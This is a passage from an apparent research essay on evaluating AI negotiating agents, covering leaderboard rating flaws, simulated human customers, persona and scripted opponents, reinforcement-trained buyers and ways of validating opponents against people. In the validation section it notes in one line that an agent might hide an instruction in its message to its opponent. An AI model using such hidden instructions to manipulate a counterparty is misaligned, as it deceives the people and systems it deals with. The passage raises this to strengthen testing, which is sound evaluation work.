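In the walk-away test, two copies of a model negotiate over the sale of a site. The buyer will accept no restrictions on how it uses the land, while the seller insists on preserving the current use. Their price limits overlap, so a model inclined to make a deal may agree on a price and ignore the conflict over land use. The test removed 83 models, so the remaining pool is probably less pliable.

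The filter is still coarse, because a model that wrongly agrees in 10% of negotiations has a 53% chance of passing six in a row. A seller that always gives away nearly all of the surplus can also pass both tests, because neither measures how the two sides split it.

The next requirement may even favour soft models. It removed 129 of the remaining 149 models, and a single failure to reach a deal could be enough to exclude one. Many of those failures may have been clumsy mistakes, such as the two sides recording different terms, but the rule would also exclude a stubborn negotiator. In a similar exercise, students and GPT-5 reached a deal in 93% of their sessions. A pair with that record would fail this requirement more than a third of the time.

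Zhu and colleagues removed near-duplicate models to stop one model family from counting too much, which is a manual version of clone invariance. Even so, eight of the final 13 models come from two developers, OpenAI and xAI. If a developer's models share bargaining habits, those habits still carry extra weight in the ratings.

### Rivals on the same side

An agent's competitors matter as well as the agents it negotiates with. In most markets a seller competes with other sellers, but tests of one buyer against one seller leave them out. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) reported a tournament that included them.

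The simulated freight market had nine kinds of negotiating program, none of them a language model. Each kind played both a carrier, which moves goods, and a shipper, which pays to have them moved. Every carrier negotiated with every shipper at the same time, for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then gave each shipper at most one carrier, with shippers preferring the lowest agreed price and carriers the highest. A carrier could therefore agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

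Two of the carriers had learned by reinforcement learning. One had trained in isolated negotiations, where the reward depended on closing at a good price. The other had trained alongside one or two rivals, and it earned the full reward only if it also won the job. The table shows how often each won a job and its average profit margin, with a missed job counting as zero:

| Market | Trained in isolation | Trained with rivals |
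|---|---|---|
| Nine carriers, nine shippers | 62%, $90.40 | 92%, $28.70 |
| Seven carriers, nine shippers | 84%, $142.00 | 93%, $35.50 |
| Nine carriers, seven shippers | 16%, $40.80 | 92%, $36.40 |

Some decline in the last row was unavoidable, because seven shippers can't hire nine carriers. But the average success rate of all nine carriers fell only from 82% to 67%, while the rate for the carrier trained in isolation fell from 62% to 16%. Its training hadn't taught it that a customer could agree on a price and then hire another carrier.

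Its earnings held up better than its success rate. The few jobs it won in the last market were worth about $255 each, up from about $146 in the balanced one, so it still earned slightly more than the carrier trained with rivals. Among the nine carriers, it ranked second in the balanced market, first when carriers were scarce and fifth when shippers were scarce.

The carrier trained with rivals had a steady success rate, but that training may not be the reason. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues note that two simple rule-based carriers, which had no training, were about as steady. They attribute the low earnings of the carrier trained with rivals to a mismatch between the information it had in training and the information it had in the tournament.

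The tournament had no human negotiators and used invented prices, so its results can't show how large the effect would be in a real market. But they do show a source of inflated scores other than pliability. An agent tested on one customer who has nowhere else to go risks less by holding out for a high price than it would in a competitive market, so its score could be too high even if that customer bargained exactly like a person.

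### What arenas should publish

The most useful addition to a leaderboard is a table of results for every pairing, split by role and with the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. In the worked example, the table would show that S accounts for all of A's lead. Zhu and colleagues have released PieArena's data, so anyone could build such a table for it.

Arenas should also recalculate the ratings with each opponent left out. With one copy of S in the pool, leaving it out puts B back in first place. With four copies, leaving out one lowers A's average only from 80% to 77.5%, and A stays first. Arenas therefore also need to leave out whole groups, such as all the models from one developer.

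Fixed reference opponents would make scores comparable over time. Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings are relative, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction, and a pool can become much tougher or softer without changing the average rating. PieArena sets Gemini 2.5 Flash's skill to zero, but that only fixes the scale's zero point. The arena also used that model under an undated name, so Google could change the model behind it.

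Better reference opponents would be dated model versions and scripted negotiators with published rules, and they should differ from each other. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) offers an earlier precedent that did not involve language models. It applied Nash averaging to 10 trained teams and kept the three that received any weight as fixed opponents. These three played in clearly different ways.

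A badly chosen reference can still mislead. When de Avila-Armenta and colleagues added language models to their market, one version of DeepSeek-R1 ran so slowly on their computer that it won a job only 3% of the time. Missing a job counted as zero, so the model still scored significantly better than the simplest rule-based carrier, which lost an average of $61 per negotiation. Publishing deal rates next to the scores would show when a model scores well despite rarely making a deal.

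At least one reference should be a group of people doing the same task under the same rules. None of these arenas has added people to a rated pool and recalculated everyone's rating, so the inflation view's prediction that aggressive agents' ratings would then fall the most remains untested.

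## Can tougher and more human-like opponents be built?

A better opponent could be one that is hard to exploit, or one that makes mistakes, refuses and retaliates as people do. An opponent can have one of these qualities without the other.

In a $100 ultimatum game, a responder who refuses anything below an even split is very hard to exploit. A proposer who tries to keep $70 earns nothing against this responder, but would average $59.50 with the US students in CORE Econ's figures. Testing against the tough responder would therefore give that proposer a score far below what it would earn with the students. A responder that copied the students would accept a $10 offer 58% of the time, so a proposer could exploit it, but only as much as it could exploit the students.

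Toughness may suit a developer who is preparing an agent for hard negotiations. Predicting how an agent will do with people requires realism.

### How model customers differ from real ones

The best evidence on realism comes from customer service. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 language models playing customers with their 451 human customers. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures: communication style, how much information the model gives, how it handles clarification, how it reacts to errors, how closely the agent's success rate with the model matches its rate with people, and how closely the model's ratings of the service match people's.

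For the first four, the researchers counted features of the conversations and calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller rate ÷ (model's rate + people's rate)

For example, GPT-4o changed strategy in 19.1% of its turns and people did so in 8.4%, which gives a similarity of 61. GPT-4o also differed from people in other ways:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
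| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model at playing the customer, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. These measures are approximate. For example, the measure of reactions to errors counts words in all the customer's turns, whether or not the agent has just made an error.

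*Lost in Simulation* shows that testing an agent with a model customer can give a fairly accurate average success rate but inaccurate rates for individual tasks. The study used 18 shop tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a model customer. The agent's average success rate was 50% with the model and 45.2% with people in the United States, a gap of about 5 points. But on tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the model, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the model, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap across the six levels was 15.1 points.

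Some of this may be chance, because a task that goes badly five times in a row will often go better the next time. But errors in opposite directions could also cancel out in a bargaining test that mixes easy and hard deals.

The agent also scored nearly 9 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer than with the older Sonnet 3.7. But the tasks may have been in the newer model's training data, so this isn't clear evidence that better models make easier customers.

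Some of these faults probably carry over to bargaining. A customer who volunteers an order number makes the agent's job easier, and several model sellers in earlier studies made the buyer's job easier by volunteering their minimum price. The size of the gap doesn't carry over, because the customer and the agent usually want the same outcome, while a buyer gains what a seller gives up. The similarity score also doesn't measure refusing offers, conceding or walking away, so a model could score 100 and still sell everything at its minimum price.

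### Personas and scripts

The easiest way to change an opponent is to describe a character in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap from the human success rate grew from 18 to 29 points. But in *Lost in Simulation*, telling model customers to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the groups where it had been largest.

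Personas can also make a bargaining opponent more stubborn without making it better at bargaining. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, had a GPT-4o partner divide camping supplies with a negotiating agent. The partner's prompt gave it a greedy persona, a fair one or none, and each version played 100 times:

| Partner's persona | Talks without a deal | Agent's points per deal | Partner's points per deal | Partner's points over all talks |
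|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 24.3 | 14.5 | 13.0 |
| Greedy | 85% | 24.3 | 16.2 | 6.7 |
| Fair | 35% | 25.2 | 13.9 | 10.8 |

The greedy partner blocked most deals, but the agent did as well as before in the 15 or so that were completed. Averaging the agent's score over completed deals alone would not show the greedy persona's effect.

Vaccaro and Curhan propose defining personas more precisely, with target levels of warmth and dominance from 0 to 100. They warn that moving from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as moving from 70 to 80, so researchers would need to measure the effect of each setting. They also see an advantage in a model's ability to stay warm when its opponent is hostile. This helps in a controlled experiment but makes the model less realistic, because people's behaviour changes with their mood and how the other side treats them.

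A script takes the decisions away from the language model altogether. For example, a seller that opens at $100, won't go below $60 and has ten turns could ask for

price after turn t = 100 − 40 × (t/10)^k

The price falls by $4 a turn if k is 1, but if k is 3, it is still $95 after five turns and then falls quickly. Flattery has no effect on the script, which treats every agent alike. But an agent can learn to wait ten turns and pay $60, whatever the value of k. A script that concedes only when the other side does would prevent this.

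Designers can also base a scripted opponent's concessions on records of human bargaining. Bergemann and colleagues describe earlier research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which patient buyers got lower prices and people bargained differently over cheap and expensive items. A script that used the same concession schedule for all products would miss that difference.

### An opponent that plans its offers

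The agent that Kwon and colleagues built could itself serve as an opponent. It knows how many points each item is worth to it, and it makes an offer in three steps:

1. A language model estimates the partner's priorities and judges whether its latest offer was fair, and whether it was more generous or greedier than the one before.
2. A program searches for offers that maximise the agent's points + (1 − λ) × the partner's points, with a cap on the agent's own points. The language model sets λ at about 0.9 for a partner that is getting greedier and about 0.3 for one that is getting more generous.
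3. The language model estimates how likely the partner is to accept each candidate, considers which bargaining tactic fits, and picks an offer.

The agent accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as its own latest proposal. It walks away if the partner concedes nothing for three turns, or if the partner twice offers less than the agent's walk-away value despite a warning.

Against the partner without a persona, the agent averaged 24.3 points per deal with the planner, up from 20.8. But it also walked away from 16% of the talks, up from 4%. The published averages imply that walking away was worth 5 points, so the planner raised the agent's average over all talks only from 20.1 to 21.2. Against the greedy partner, the agent with the planner averaged just 7.9.

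Negotiators can't easily exploit this opponent by refusing to budge, but that doesn't make it human-like. No people negotiated with it. Six experts judged its offers more strategic than those of the ordinary model, but their judgments don't measure how often a person would have walked away.

### Training an opponent for profit

Reinforcement learning can make a model much tougher if the reward is right. In Bergemann and colleagues' training, a model could earn at most 1 of 2.5 possible reward points for its share of the surplus, and the rest were for valid messages and consistent behaviour. This may partly explain why their models' surplus could fall during training.

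Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with a simpler reward:

(budget − price) ÷ |budget − seller's cost|

Ending without a deal scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores −1. A bad deal is therefore worse than no deal, unlike in Bergemann and colleagues' reward. The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that practised on 802 products against a copy of the original model. Software stopped the seller from accepting less than its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that mistake.

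The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which led to more failed negotiations. It then raised its openings a little, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of the possible deals. The table compares its average reward on new products with that of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort:

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Model used in training | 0.77 | 0.40 |
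| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Begging persona | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting persona | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Stubborn persona | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Against the unfamiliar GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer lost almost half of its reward and the GPT-5.4 buyer lost more than half, so that seller was probably just tougher. The deal rates are a clearer warning that the trained buyer may have learned quirks of its training opponent. Its rate fell from 92% to 75%, while the GPT-5.4 buyer's stayed above 90%.

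This buyer would be a poor substitute for a person. It took 84% of the surplus in its deals with the training seller, while human buyers and sellers split the surplus almost evenly in Heddaya and colleagues' house negotiations. In one example, it had a budget of $56 for an item listed at $70, opened at $10 and paid $30. Some human sellers would have walked away from a $10 offer, but no people took part in the study. Against this buyer, a seller agent that does reasonably well with people might look hopeless.

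### Learning from human conversations

The most promising route to realism is to train on what people actually wrote. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, built two simulated users this way, the larger with 9 billion parameters. The training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the human user's next message in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of text.
2. It studied 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. It learned to write a private thought before each message.
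3. It practised 24 tasks with reinforcement learning. One of them rewarded it for acting out 13 difficult behaviours taken from real conversations, such as adding requirements late, refusing to clarify, or insisting on something impossible.

In a third of the cases for that last task, the model was not prompted to be difficult, and it remained cooperative. That matters because an opponent that is difficult with everyone would be no more realistic than one that is always agreeable.

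Phan and colleagues then used the simulators as customers on τ-bench. Here the similarity score leaves out customers' ratings of the service:

| Customer | Average gap from human success rate | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 8.1 points | 91.8 |
| MIMESIS (larger version) | 6.9 points | 80.2 |
| Osim-8B, another purpose-built simulator | 13.5 points | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8 points | 76.7 |
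| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.2 points | 73.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.8 points | 69.3 |

The agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when the three commercial models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. This counts against the catch-up view that newer models will make realistic opponents without special training.

However, the human figure needs checking, because Zhou and colleagues also found exactly 63.6%, but with GPT-5.2 as the agent, whereas Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5. If Phan and colleagues reused the older human results, part of the gap would come from the newer agent being better at the task. MIMESIS would also have matched the wrong target and might be harder to serve than a real customer. The imitation is imperfect in any case, since a judge model could tell its conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

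An agent trained with MIMESIS also scored higher than one trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine unfamiliar simulated users they faced, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. In a persuasion task with one of these users, the agent scored 50.4 before training, 42.5 after training with GPT-5.5 and 63.5 after training with MIMESIS. Practising on the wrong persuadee may therefore make a persuader worse, though this is one result from one simulated user.

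Phan and colleagues didn't report testing these agents on people, but *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants trained with simulators on people. People preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from human users to the untrained version 58.1% of the time, and to one trained with an ordinary role-playing model 57.3% of the time. This is the best evidence that a more human-like simulator can produce an agent that works better with people, but the task was collaboration, not bargaining.

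Training data for bargaining opponents would have to include people refusing, stalling and walking away. The choice of examples also matters. Oh and colleagues trained a buyer on negotiations that human judges preferred, which teaches it what people consider good bargaining, but most people may not bargain that well.

Base models offer another way to copy people's decisions, because they predicted acceptances and refusals better than chat-tuned models once a negotiation was under way. At each offer, a base model would estimate the probability that a person accepts. A program would randomly accept or refuse based on that probability, and a chat-tuned model would write the reply. This would avoid having one polite assistant make every decision, but the tester would first have to correct any probabilities that are too high or too low. None of these studies has tried such an opponent in a live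 negotiation.

### A procedure for validating an opponent

Moore and colleagues' Bayesian-network persuadee shows why a convincing conversation isn't enough, since it seemed human to a judge model but predicted people's beliefs hardly better than a plain model did. A bargaining opponent should pass more specific checks:

1. Choose a task and a group of people, and record them negotiating. Set aside some of the people and some versions of the task before building the opponent.
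2. Make the same offers to people and to the opponent, and compare how often they refuse *each* offer.
3. Compare the timing of concessions, by measuring how much of its total concession each side has made by each turn. Compare the variation between negotiators as well as the average.
4. Change only the opening offer, and compare how far the final price or last counteroffer moves. The scripted sale of a pharmaceutical plant, from Petrowsky and colleagues' experiments, would work for this.
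5. Compare how often people and the opponent walk away, separately for negotiations where a good deal exists and where none does.
6. Have several agents with different styles negotiate with the opponent and with the people set aside in step 1. Check whether each agent gets about the same score from both, and whether the ranking is the same.

The ultimatum game shows why average refusal rates aren't enough in step 2. The US students refused 42% of $10 offers, 15% of $30 offers and no $50 offers, an average of 19%. Against an opponent that refuses 19% of offers, whatever their size, the agent that keeps $90 would average $72.90 and come first. Against the students, it averages $52.20 and finishes behind the agent that keeps $70.

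Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that the most realistic simulator doesn't always rank agents best, so steps 2 to 5 are necessary. Step 6 is necessary because an agent might try something that no person in the records did, such as hiding an instruction in its message.

A stricter version of step 6 would train a new agent against the opponent and measure how much of the improvement carries over to people, because training tends to find weaknesses that ordinary agents don't expose. Suh and colleagues did this for assistants and found that testing them on simulators they hadn't trained with gave similar results to testing them with people. Testing on new simulators could therefore be a first check that needs no human participants, though it could miss a weakness that all the simulators share.

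### Cost and overfitting

Many developers can afford validation with people. GPT-5's share in its 40 job negotiations with students had a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 points across individual results. With the same variation, a margin of 5 points would take about 140 negotiations per agent. At half an hour each and $12 an hour, wages would total about $840 per agent.

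Ranking similar agents takes more negotiations. A tester would need about 560 with each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between them.

Training with people is far more expensive. Phan and colleagues trained their agent for 100 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 8 attempts at each task, for a total of 51,200 conversations. At $6 per conversation, human partners would cost over $300,000. Simulators therefore make most sense for training and early comparisons, though they also cost money to build. The first stage of MIMESIS's training used 32 high-end chips for nearly five days.

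A small sample of negotiations with people can also correct an estimate from a large simulation, as in the mixed method that Vaccaro and Curhan describe. Suppose an agent takes 68% of the surplus in thousands of negotiations against a model. People then play a random sample of the same cases, in which the agent takes 66% against the model and 54% against people. The simplest correction subtracts this 12-point difference from 68%, giving an estimate of 56% against people. Its margin of error still depends mainly on the size of the human sample.

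Opponents can be overfitted, just as agents can. If a developer keeps adjusting an opponent until it passes with the same group of people, the opponent may end up matching that group's peculiarities, so the final check should use new people. Zhou and colleagues recommend that this human test cover easy and hard tasks from each domain and that testers report whether their main conclusions still hold.

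### Which people to imitate

Human opponents differ, so there is no single kind to copy. *Lost in Simulation* compared white Americans who speak Standard American English with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, and the gaps between simulated and human results were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age range. A simulated customer that matched the overall American success rate of 45.2% would be wrong for both groups.

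The choice of participants could reverse a ranking in bargaining, as it did with the students and farmers in the ultimatum game. A company should therefore recruit people like the suppliers or customers its agent will meet, and tell them they are dealing with an AI if real counterparties will know. A safety team testing persuasion needs separate results for people who are unusually easy to persuade, because an average over everyone could hide a serious risk to them.
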